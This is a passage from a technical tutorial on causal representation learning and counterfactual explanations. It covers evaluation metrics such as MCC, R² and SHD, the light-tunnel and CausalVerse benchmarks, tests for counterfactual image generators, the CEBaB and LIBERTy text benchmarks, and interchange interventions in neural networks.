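The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The analyst pairs each learned variable with a different true variable, choosing the pairing with the strongest correlations overall, and averages the absolute values of those correlations. The order, sign and scale of the learned variables therefore do not affect the score, and perfect recovery gives a score of 1.

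For example, take the speed z₁ and the gap z₂ from the driving example, and suppose that a method learns

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5·z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.5·z₁ + z₂.

If speed and gap are independent and each has variance 1, ẑ₁ has a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with speed and 0.45 with the gap. For ẑ₂, the correlations are 0.45 with speed and 0.89 with the gap. The best pairing matches ẑ₁ with speed and ẑ₂ with the gap, so the MCC is 0.89.

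R² is the share of a true factor's variance that a prediction from the learned variables explains. An R² matrix has one entry for each pair of learned variable and true factor. With linear predictions, the entries are squared correlations, so here they are 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.20 elsewhere. Perfect recovery of independent factors would give 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

Many papers instead predict each factor from all the learned variables. In the example, the resulting R² is 1 for both speed and gap, because the two equations that define z₁ and z₂ can be solved for speed and gap. An R² of 1 shows that the representation has lost no information about the factors, but not whether it has separated them.

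Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the differences between the learned causal graph and the true one. Each missing or extra arrow counts as one error, and under a common convention a reversed arrow counts as two. If speed affects the gap, omitting that arrow adds 1 to the SHD, while reversing it adds 2. A low SHD may therefore mean only that a method found few arrows. *CausalArena* (2026) compared methods on measured variables from an optical experiment. One method found none of the true arrows and had an SHD of 57, while GIES found 72% of them but added so many false ones that its SHD was 71.

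### How correlated factors improve a poor score

Suppose that faster drivers leave longer gaps, so that speed and gap have a correlation ρ of 0.8. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, derive the correlation between each learned variable and its partner for a blend like the one above:

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

where ε is the amount of the other factor in the blend, here 0.5. The MCC rises from 0.89 to 0.98, although the encoder is exactly the same.

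| | Independent factors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| MCC of the blend | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| R² on the diagonal, blend | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| R² off the diagonal, blend | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| R² off the diagonal, perfect recovery | 0 | 0.64 |

The better score does not improve the explanations, because changing one learned variable still changes both true factors, as it did with the rotated coordinates. Lowering ẑ₁ by 0.5 while holding ẑ₂ fixed lowers the speed by 0.67 and raises the gap by 0.33. An analyst who treats ẑ₁ as speed can therefore still be wrong about whether the car would have braked.

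Joshi and colleagues prove that, for blends like this one, the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. They also found that a representation that kept only one of ten factors scored 1 on their version of MCC, which averages only over matched pairs. With half as many learned variables as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. They recommend reporting the score of a random encoder next to every result. MCC is widely used. Of the 62 papers in their review, 25 relied on it and nine on R².

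When factors are correlated, Joshi and colleagues prefer the R² that uses all the learned variables together. This score does not rise with the correlation, but it can't detect blending, so a what-if question about one factor needs a stricter test. If the experimenter controls the factors, the simplest remedy is to vary them independently in the test data.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score called T-MEX, which uses statistical tests to check whether each learned variable still depends on a given true factor once all the other true factors are fixed. The score counts the results that differ from the pattern the theorem guarantees. In the example, ẑ₁ still varies with the gap when speed is fixed, and ẑ₂ still varies with speed when the gap is fixed. With enough data, T-MEX would therefore count two mismatches whether or not speed and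 gap are correlated. However, Joshi and colleagues rate it as only partly robust to correlation, and like MCC and R², it requires the true factors.

### A test with real light

Researchers usually test new methods on synthetic data generated to fit the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real system simple enough that any general-purpose method ought to work on it. The system is a light tunnel, a long chamber with a light source at one end, two polarising filters on rotating frames, a camera and several sensors. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers, θ₁ and θ₂. These are the causal variables that a method has to recover from the images and sensor readings.

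The physics is well understood. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor of cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends only on the difference between their angles. Different inputs always produce different images, so subtler effects must reveal the individual angles. A small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs predicted the inputs for new images with an R² of 0.976, which shows that the images contain the information needed to recover the inputs.

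Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each with five random starts. They repeated every experiment on a synthetic control, which used the same inputs but replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator. In the simulator, a small neural network generated the images, and physical formulas generated the sensor readings.

The first method, contrastive CRL by Buchholz and colleagues, learns to distinguish datasets from different interventions. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from ordinary conditions and 10,000 from an intervention on each input. CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 steps, split between training and testing, with a record of which input, if any, had been changed at each step. The experimenters scored CITRIS on 1,000 extra samples with independent inputs, so that correlation between inputs could not inflate the result.

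| Method and score | Real data | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, SHD (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² on the diagonal (higher is better) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, largest R² off the diagonal (lower is better) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Contrastive CRL assigns a strength to every possible arrow, and Gamella and colleagues kept the strongest ones until the learned graph had as many arrows as the true graph. Each misplaced arrow adds 2 to the SHD, 1 for the false arrow and 1 for the true arrow it displaced. An SHD of 2.0 therefore means one misplaced arrow, and 7.6 means almost four on average. A user who did not know the true graph would not know how many arrows to keep, so these figures somewhat overstate how accurate the method would be in practice.

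The MCC of 0.891 on the control also does not rule out that the learned variables were blends. The blended speed and gap scored about the same with independent factors, whereas the tunnel's inputs were correlated.

The third, multiview method looks for factors that two sets of measurements share. Gamella and colleagues paired the camera images with three other sets of readings, one from sensors that respond only to the coloured lights and one from a sensor on each of the two polarisers. The method recovered the colours fairly well. In a search over settings, the runs with the main experiment's batch size and learning rate gave an R² of about 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. But the method failed to recover the polariser angles, with an R² of only about 0.38 for each angle when it was the shared factor.

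This failure is surprising because each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The encoders for those sensors learned to pass the angle through, but the image encoder did not learn to extract it. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with the true angles as labels, its R² was 0.993.

### Violated assumptions and failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training does not find the solution the theorem describes. The synthetic control helps separate these causes. If a method works on the control but fails on the real data, the cause is probably something about the real mixing process. If it fails on both, the real mixing process cannot be the whole explanation.

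Contrastive CRL fits the first pattern. Its theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same image, but in the tunnel the light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. The amount of noise in the images also depends on the polariser angles, so a method can't easily subtract it. Changing the training settings did not help, and the average score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations.

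Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. That is the most likely explanation, but the simulator also smooths out some of the reflections from the polariser frames, so the simulated control images differ from the real ones in more than noise. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would better isolate its effect.

Gamella and colleagues describe the interventions as adding a fixed amount to the average of one input. If the interventions left the influence of that input's causes intact, the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues would not guarantee recovery of the graph, even with perfect data. This limitation would affect the real and simulated images equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

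The multiview method's trouble with the angles looks like failed training. The method also failed on the control, and the supervised result rules out both missing information and an encoder that is too small. Violated assumptions did not predict where the method would fail. The sensors for the coloured lights sometimes give similar readings for different colours, which breaks an assumption of the theorem, yet the method recovered the colours and not the angles, whose sensors met the assumption.

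The cause is unknown for CITRIS. Its components train together, and Gamella and colleagues suspect that a failure in one spreads to the rest. Doubling the training time did not help. They left out a step in the original experiments that used the true factors to choose the best version of the model, because a real user would not have those factors. They found no sign that leaving it out affected the score. Both CITRIS and the multiview method may have had too little data. Lee and colleagues note that researchers understand little about how learned causal representations improve with more data, even in linear models.

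### What the light tunnel cannot show

Software generated the five inputs from equations that matched each method's assumptions, and the tunnel then turned them into images. The study therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about the causal graph or equations. Success on the tunnel would also have been weak evidence that a method works on other images, such as street scenes.

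The choice of methods limits the conclusion too. Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, favouring those with usable code. They reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted the original authors, so a simple programming mistake is less likely. But a different network or training procedure might have done better, and one method's failure does not show that its whole family would fail.

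They also corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and colleagues. The new version clarifies that different inputs always give different images, which many theorems require. It also corrects a statement about the R² used to score the multiview method. When inputs are correlated, a method can score well above zero on a factor it was supposed to discard. For example, the search over settings gave an R² of 0.64 for the second polariser's angle when the shared factors were the colours. The correction note lists no change to the scores.

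Since then, no CRL method appears to have recovered all five inputs from the real images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from the same benchmark for a different task, predicting how one light sensor responds to the red light when the polariser angles are hidden.

### Other tests

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark built from simulated scenes, including falling objects, robots and traffic. The factors are known, but the data do not necessarily meet any method's assumptions. On three sets of still images, a supervised network had an average MCC of 0.99, while the four CRL methods ranged from 0.26 to 0.58. Three of the four had a high R², between 0.84 and 0.97. They kept most of the information about the factors without separating them, much like the blend of speed and gap. Two of these three are designed to recover factors only in blocks, so a low MCC does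 not mean they failed at what they were designed to do.

Some of the other failures came from unsuitable data. The method with the highest MCC needs more than the four environments it received, and its score clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated enough of them. In a separate test on images of people indoors, they gave the method wrong environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. On two sets of videos, no method had an MCC above about 0.25. The images in *CausalVerse* have no sensor noise, so it does not test the weakness that the tunnel exposed in contrastive CRL.

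Fewer methods model the noise explicitly. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) estimates the causal variables and the amount of measurement noise together, and its estimates were more accurate than those of the alternatives tested. The tests used synthetic and semi-synthetic data based on a network of signalling proteins in cells. They also assumed a linear mixing function, a known causal graph and known intervention targets, so the results are weak evidence about performance on images. Researchers have also applied CRL to real cell and climate data, but they can't compute an MCC there because the true factors are unknown.

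### Checks without the true factors

An engineer who learns causal variables from a car's camera is in the same position. Four checks can still reveal particular failures.

The easiest test is to train the method several times from different random starts and compare the results. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) does this by computing the MCC between pairs of learned representations. Disagreement means either that the data fit several representations or that training is unstable, and in both cases an explanation would depend on the random seed. This check would have revealed a problem with contrastive CRL on the real tunnel data, where the five starts produced very different graphs. Agreement proves much less, because runs can share the same error. On the synthetic control, every start had one misplaced arrow, and two runs that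 learn the same blend of speed and gap agree perfectly. Correlated variables and small samples also inflate this MCC, so the comparison should include random encoders.

A second check is to leave some interventions out of training and predict their effects. Yao, Huang and colleagues count a latent causal model as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies, and this check applies the same standard. If the learned model has a reversed arrow or represents a blend of variables as one variable, it will tend to predict the wrong effects. But leaving out the only intervention on a variable may make that variable impossible to identify, so it is better to leave out new combinations or strengths of the interventions used in training. In the tunnel, one could train on separate changes to the red light and the first polariser, then predict the images when both change at once. Even if these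 predictions were perfect, counterfactuals about individual cases would depend on assumptions about the noise.

To test whether a method depends on clean measurements, engineers can record the same scene several times and check whether the learned variables stay the same. They should also retrain the method on noisier data, since noise can prevent it from finding the right variables. If a little extra noise changes the learned variables or the graph, the results on the original recordings are also suspect, because those recordings already contain noise.

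The last check is to run the whole procedure on a simulator with known factors, using the same amount of data and similar correlations between the factors. If the method fails on simulated data that meet its assumptions, the likely causes are failed training, a programming error or too little data, and there is little reason to trust its variables on real recordings. A supervised network trained on the same simulated images can show whether they contain the necessary information. Success rules out these problems only in the simulator. For example, Contrastive CRL had an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images of the tunnel but failed on the real ones.

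## Producing the changed input and measuring how the decision responds

Once we know the causal variables behind an image, from labels or from a learned representation, we can change one of them, produce the image that would have resulted, and run the classifier on it. We need a neural network to generate that image, and if it generates the image badly, we can reach a false conclusion about the classifier.

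### From a changed variable to a changed image

A deep structural causal model is an SCM whose equations are neural networks. Kladny and colleagues use one for the handwritten digits mentioned earlier, in which thicker strokes are brighter. One network computes brightness from thickness and a noise term. Another draws the image from thickness, brightness and a longer list of noise terms that represents everything else about the digit, such as its shape and slant. Both networks can run in reverse to recover the noise from an observed case.

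Suppose a classifier labels a digit as a 7, and we want to know whether it would still have labeled it a 7 if the stroke had been thicker.

1. Encode the case. Run the networks in reverse to recover the brightness noise and the image noise.
2. Set the thickness to its new value.
3. Carry the change to the descendants by recomputing the brightness from the new thickness and the old brightness noise.
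4. Decode. Draw an image from the new thickness, the new brightness and the old image noise.
5. Run the classifier on the new image.

The first four steps carry out abduction, action and prediction. The new image is x′ = f(f⁻¹(x, a), a′), where x is the original image, f is the network that generates images, and a and a′ are the original and new values of the image's direct causes.

Most generators of this kind need labelled variables, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, but a decoder can also generate images from learned variables. Any mixing of variables in the representation then appears in the image.

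An early method by O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, needs neither labels nor a causal graph. It trains a generator to reproduce the real data while concentrating whatever affects the classifier's output in a few learned factors. The user changes one of those factors and observes how the picture and the output change. Because the method makes the factors independent of each other, changing one has no downstream effect on the others. The result can show what the classifier responds to, but not what else would have been different in the world.

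### Deep backtracking

For backtracking counterfactuals, Kladny and colleagues replace the second and third steps with the search over noise terms described earlier. They minimize the weighted sum of squared changes to the noise while requiring the chosen variables to take their new values. Since the causal equations are now neural networks, no formula gives the solution. The algorithm starts from the actual noise, replaces the equations with a linear approximation, solves the resulting problem exactly, and repeats from that solution. A second version adds random steps and returns a range of counterfactuals instead of the most probable one.

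Kladny and colleagues tried this on celebrity photographs labelled for age, gender, beard and baldness, allowing at most two noise terms to change. To give an elderly woman a beard, the search changed her gender and kept her age. Baldness then increased, because the assumed graph makes it depend on age and gender. A comparison method without causal equations also changed the gender but left baldness unchanged.

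To explain a classifier this way, we add its output to the model as a final variable with no noise term of its own, and ask for a different decision. If the model contains only an image and a classifier, the method becomes the nearest-input search of Wachter and colleagues, but over the image's noise term instead of its pixels.

### How a generated image can mislead

A generator can change a feature that is merely correlated with the requested one, or fail to change a feature that depends on it. Pan and Bareinboim tested for both errors on pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar across the top. Digits with higher values are more often red because of a hidden common cause, and a higher value makes a bar less likely. If a red 3 with a bar had been a 6, it would still have been red. The data and the causal graph also imply at least a 66% probability that the bar would have disappeared.

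| Generator | Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 | Removing the bar from a green 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns correlations between features (CVAE) | Often changes the colour and rarely removes the bar | Often changes the colour and the digit |
| Treats features as independent (CGN) | Keeps the colour and the bar | Changes only the bar |
| Follows the causal graph (ANCM) | Keeps the colour and usually removes the bar | Changes only the bar |

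The second generator is right about the green 1 only because nothing in the graph depends on the bar.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that a generator that reproduces the data and follows the causal graph always gives counterfactual probabilities within the optimal bounds. For the young man without grey hair discussed earlier, the probability that he would have grey hair if he were old is between 25% and 50%. An edit that ages his face but always leaves his hair unchanged implies 0%, which is wrong under every causal model that fits the data and the graph. A generator that gives 30% may also be wrong, but the data and the graph are not enough to detect the error.

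This guarantee covers only a *care set*, the labelled features that the user has decided matter. If a classifier relies on wrinkles but nobody labelled them, the generator can satisfy the theorem and still lead to the wrong decision.

The third kind of error is an adversarial perturbation, which flips the decision without changing anything meaningful. Pan and Bareinboim note that early methods for counterfactual image editing typically searched for such perturbations. Using a generator does not rule them out. In deep backtracking, for example, the image noise has many unnamed dimensions, and a search for a different decision could find a small change in them that exploits a weakness of the classifier while thickness and brightness stay the same.

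It is safer to choose the new value of a named variable first and generate the image without using the classifier, because the image then can't be optimized to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The edited image could still flip the decision by accident, because generating an image introduces small errors. A simple control is to encode and decode the original image without changing any variable. If the decision flips on that copy, a flip on the edited image is not evidence that the thicker stroke mattered.

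### Testing the generator

Nobody has the true counterfactual image to compare with the generated one, so *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tests properties that counterfactuals must have in any causal model. Here, edit(x, a, a′) is the image the generator produces from x when the causes change from a to a′, and d is a distance between images.

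| Test | What it measures | What a generator can still do wrong after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | d(x, edit(x, a, a)), the damage done when nothing changes | Ignore every requested change |
| Reversibility | d(x, edit(edit(x, a, a′), a′, a)), the damage after changing a cause and changing it back | Ignore every change, or make a wrong change that it can undo |
| Effectiveness | Whether a separate predictor finds the requested values in the new image | Draw the right feature on what is otherwise a different image |
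| Realism | Whether the new image resembles real ones | Draw a realistic image that answers another question |

A generator can get a perfect score of 0 on both composition and reversibility by returning the original image unchanged. When Monteiro and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, the predictor classified the output as the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about chance level. A decoder that did not use the original image had 97% effectiveness but a composition error of 19.0. An ordinary variational autoencoder reached 99% effectiveness with an error of 6.0, but after ten rounds of encoding and decoding with no change requested, its error had grown to 17.4, almost as high as the decoder's.

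Improving a generator's score on one test can also worsen its score on another. On photographs of faces, Monteiro and colleagues used a generator with 42 groups of noise variables. When they recovered all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the effectiveness score for changing the smile was 0.85 out of 1. When they recovered only eight, effectiveness improved to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore warns that the scores can't identify the best generator unless one scores best on all three tests.

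Newer generators use diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the same three tests. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), whose method strengthens requested features as the image is generated, omits the composition test on the grounds that it is ill-defined for this kind of sampling.

Effectiveness is the only one of the three that can expose correlated changes, and only if we also check the features that should have stayed the same. Monteiro and colleagues trained a generator on digits whose colour depended on the digit. When they then changed the digit, the colour was off by an average of 10.7% of the colour range, compared with 1.3% for a generator trained on independent colours. Resampling the training data to weaken the correlation reduced the error only to 6.4%, because some combinations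 of digit and colour never occurred. When just 1% of the training digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error to 2.3%.

The predictor can learn the same correlation as the generator. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their predictor on the correlated digits, it recognised 90.7% of digits instead of 99.2%, though the ranking of the generators hardly changed. The predictor should also be a different network from the classifier under study, because an adversarial change that fools the classifier would fool an identical predictor too, and would then pass as a real change to the digit. For a visible feature such as a smile, people can check a sample of images.

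O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that changed inputs should be realistic, since an applicant learns nothing from hearing that a negative number of late payments would have won the loan. Their training objective therefore rewards generated data that match the distribution of real data. But realism is the wrong test for some interventions. The bright, thin digit described earlier is unrealistic, yet it is the correct result of an intervention on brightness. A realism test also misses adversarial changes, because they are too small for people to see.

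### When the counterfactual is unique

According to *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), composition, effectiveness and reversibility are necessary and sufficient properties of counterfactuals in any causal model. A generator that satisfies all three perfectly therefore behaves like some causal model, but not necessarily the right one.

Suppose that a photograph taken on a dull day has brightness u, where u is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. One generator computes the brightness it would have had on a sunny day as 10 + u, and another computes it as 10 − u. Both produce sunny photographs with brightness spread evenly from 7 to 13, so both fit the data and their photographs look equally realistic. Both also leave a photograph unchanged when the weather stays the same, and recover the original when the weather changes back. But for a dull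 photograph with brightness 2, the first gives 12 and the second gives 8. If a classifier's answer changes at brightness 10, changing the weather changes the answer under the first generator but not under the second.

We can choose between them using the earlier assumption that more noise always means a larger value. The photograph then keeps its rank. A brightness of 2 is higher than five-sixths of dull photographs, and 12 is higher than five-sixths of sunny ones. More generally, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) notes that observational data determine individual counterfactuals for a single-number variable if the variable strictly increases with its noise and the noise is independent of the variable's causes.

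An image consists of many numbers, which have no obvious rank. Requiring the network to be invertible is not enough, because we could rotate the noise, as we rotated speed and gap earlier, and get another invertible network that fits the same data. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend "increasing" to many dimensions with the condition

⟨f(a, u₁) − f(a, u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0,

which means that moving the noise in some direction never moves the image in the opposite direction. They then use optimal transport, which looks for the way of turning noise into images that moves everything by the smallest total squared distance. Under technical conditions on the densities, exactly one such map exists, and it satisfies the inequality.

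This makes the answer unique. Earlier deep generators could not guarantee uniqueness, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that those generators therefore can't support causal claims. But the uniqueness comes from assumptions. The map is unique only for a given noise distribution, which the analyst has to choose. There is also no general reason why the process that produces real photographs should take the shortest route from noise to image, and observational data can't test whether it does, because rival maps fit equally well. Kladny and colleagues similarly acknowledge that data alone can't rule out failures of invertibility, such as when a variable is the square of its noise.

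An explanation based on a generated image should therefore state the graph, the assumption about the noise and the test scores.

### The effect of a concept on a text classifier

The same questions arise for text, where the changes usually concern concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. The *causal concept effect* is the average change in a classifier's output f(X) when an intervention changes concept C from c to c′:

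E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

The individual version compares one text with its own counterfactual. A correlational estimate instead subtracts the average output for texts that happen to have C = c from the average for those with C = c′.

These can differ greatly. For example, in a set of 100 reviews, restaurants with good food might also tend to be quiet, though neither causes the other. A classifier starts each review at 2 stars, adds 2 if the review praises the food, and adds 0.1 if it describes the room as quiet.

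| Reviews | Food | Room | Classifier's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Good | Quiet | 4.1 |
| 5 | Good | Noisy | 4.0 |
| 5 | Bad | Quiet | 2.1 |
| 45 | Bad | Noisy | 2.0 |

Quiet restaurants average 3.9 stars and noisy ones 2.2, a difference of 1.7, and the correlation between quietness and rating is 0.82. But if we rewrite any noisy review to describe a quiet room and change nothing else, the rating rises by only 0.1. The claim "The classifier would have given a much better rating if the room had been quiet" is therefore false for all 50 noisy reviews.

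Every individual effect in this example is the same. In other cases, large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so a causal concept effect near zero does not show that the concept was irrelevant to a particular decision.

### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) measured such effects on real text in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people checked each aspect, and their majority verdict matched the intended change in 99% of the edits. Five people also gave each text an overall star rating.

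Researchers can use the benchmark to compare how a model responds to each change with how people respond. The figures below are for BERT, a language model trained here to predict the star rating.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

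Abraham and colleagues describe the two as well aligned, and the order is the same. But the model gives service about 45% more weight than people do, which would matter to a restaurant that wanted to know why its predicted rating was low.

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB mainly to test explanation methods. They compared each method's estimate of how the model's output would change with the actual change on the rewritten review. To estimate the effect of better food on one review, their very simple baseline found another real review with good food and the same other aspects. It then took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. In the invented example above, this baseline would correctly give 0.1.

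This baseline did best overall against six published methods, although one of them, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation, tied with it at predicting the direction of the effect. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect of the review, while several of the other methods had no information about whether the aspect was becoming better or worse. Even so, methods that examine a model's internals ought to beat one that only looks up a similar review.

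CEBaB's counterfactuals are also edited reviews, not the reviews that diners would have written after a different meal. A diner who enjoyed the food might have been kinder about the slow service. Because the rewriters had to keep everything else fixed, CEBaB measures how the classifier responds to a change in one aspect of the text, without the further changes that a different meal might have caused in the rest of the review.

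### Texts generated from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) include the knock-on effects in *LIBERTy* by writing the causal model themselves. Their three datasets contain job applicants' personal statements, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. Each dataset has at least eight concepts, linked by known equations. In the job data, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality only through variables such as education and work experience.

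The equations produce a value for every concept. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then writes the text from those values, along with an invented persona and a template for the structure. To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recompute its descendants with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. They also turn off random sampling, so the same inputs should always give the same text.

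The experiments tested eight explanation methods on five models. The table gives averages for four methods that explain individual decisions. The error combines three distances between the estimated and true effects. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability, so guessing should score about 0.5.

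| Method | Error (lower is better) | Ordering (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with matching predicted concepts, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal representation (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

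Counterfactuals written by language models beat matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy they ordered the effects no better than guessing, even though the prompt specified which other concepts to keep and which could change. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which CEBaB rewards, whereas LIBERTy rewards agreement with the process that generated the data. If so, a fluent rewrite is weak evidence about what would have happened. The best method's error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa, a small model trained on the same task, but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o.

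LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact only within its artificial world. Toker and colleagues call them "silver" and do not claim that their equations match real hiring or medicine. Even with random sampling turned off, GPT-4o can reword unrelated sentences when one concept in its instructions changes, so part of a measured effect may come from the rewording.

The benchmark also shows how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is unusually insensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. Changing an applicant's gender moved its predictions by 0.21, compared with a true effect of 0.37 in the job data. But changing a nurse's race moved its predictions by 0.72, more than for any other model and well above the true effect of 0.48. GPT-4o was also less sensitive than the specially trained models to symptoms such as headache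 and weakness. It was not trained on these datasets, which could explain much of its lower sensitivity even if safety training had no effect.

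## Changing a model's internal state to test what drives its output

CEBaB and LIBERTy show how a model's output changes when its input text changes, but not how the model computes that output. Two models could give the same output for every text while computing it differently. To study the computation, researchers change the model's internal state while it runs.

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, overwrite some of them and let the remaining layers run as usual. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that nobody has this kind of access to a brain. For artificial networks, the main limit is the amount of computing required.

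In the loan example, we had to infer the applicant's noise term. We don't have to do this for a network whose internal state we can access, because it has no unobserved noise once we fix any randomness in its computation. We can then rerun the same case with one activation changed and observe the result. It is still difficult to know what the changed activation represents.

### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

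Ablation removes the contribution of part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Activation patching is a broader term for replacing activations with other values, often ones recorded during a different run. An interchange intervention replaces them with the values they take when the same network processes another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that interchange interventions set each component only to values it actually takes, unlike adding noise or fixing a component at a constant.

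Suppose a network adds three numbers, and our explanation is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. On the input (2+3)+4, it outputs 9. We run it on (1+1)+5 and record the activations that we think hold the partial sum, which should be 2. We then run it on (2+3)+4 again and replace the same activations with the recorded ones. If the explanation is right, the network should now compute 2+4 and output 6.

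An output of 7, the answer to (1+1)+5, would suggest that the activations encode the whole sum. An output of 9 would suggest that they don't matter here, or that another part of the network compensates for the change. An output of 6 is informative because it is not the answer to either input. As a further check, we could take the activations from (1+4)+8. The partial sum is again 5, so the output should stay at 9.

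Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They could replace each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, adding the first two numbers first explained the model's output better than starting with any other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. But even this explanation predicted only some of the outputs correctly.

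### Scoring an explanation

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. Let N be the network and H the proposed explanation, written as a structural causal model. Each test uses a base input b and a source input s. Then

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; P ← P(s))],

where n is the number of tests, Z is the part of the network's state that we replace, P is the matching variable in the explanation, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

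An explanation can score perfectly without being useful. Pîslar and colleagues also tested the explanation that the network computes the total in some unspecified way and then outputs it. This explanation scored 100% at every layer, because replacing everything that determines the answer also replaces the answer.

Causal abstraction is the exact relationship that IIA approximates. The explanation H is a causal abstraction of the network N if we can translate the network's states into values of H's variables, using a function τ, and translate interventions on N into interventions on H, using a function ω, so that

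τ(N after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the explanation.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not specify where in the network each variable is. A *constructive* causal abstraction also gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Together the neurons represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂", although neither does so alone.

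### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

A network may also store a variable as a direction in its activations, so that every neuron holds part of it. Suppose two neurons in the addition network store the partial sum p and the third number z as

h₁ = 0.8p − 0.6z and h₂ = 0.6p + 0.8z,

and the rest of the network computes 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals p + z. On (2+3)+4 the neurons are at (1.6, 6.2), and on (1+1)+5 they are at (−1.4, 5.2). If we insert only the first neuron's value from the second input, the output is 8.4. If we insert only the second neuron's value, it is 7.6. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore lead us to reject a correct explanation.

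Rotating the activations solves this. The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ recovers p, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ recovers z. We set p to 2, keep z at 4 and rotate back. The neurons are then at (−0.8, 4.4), and the output is exactly 6.

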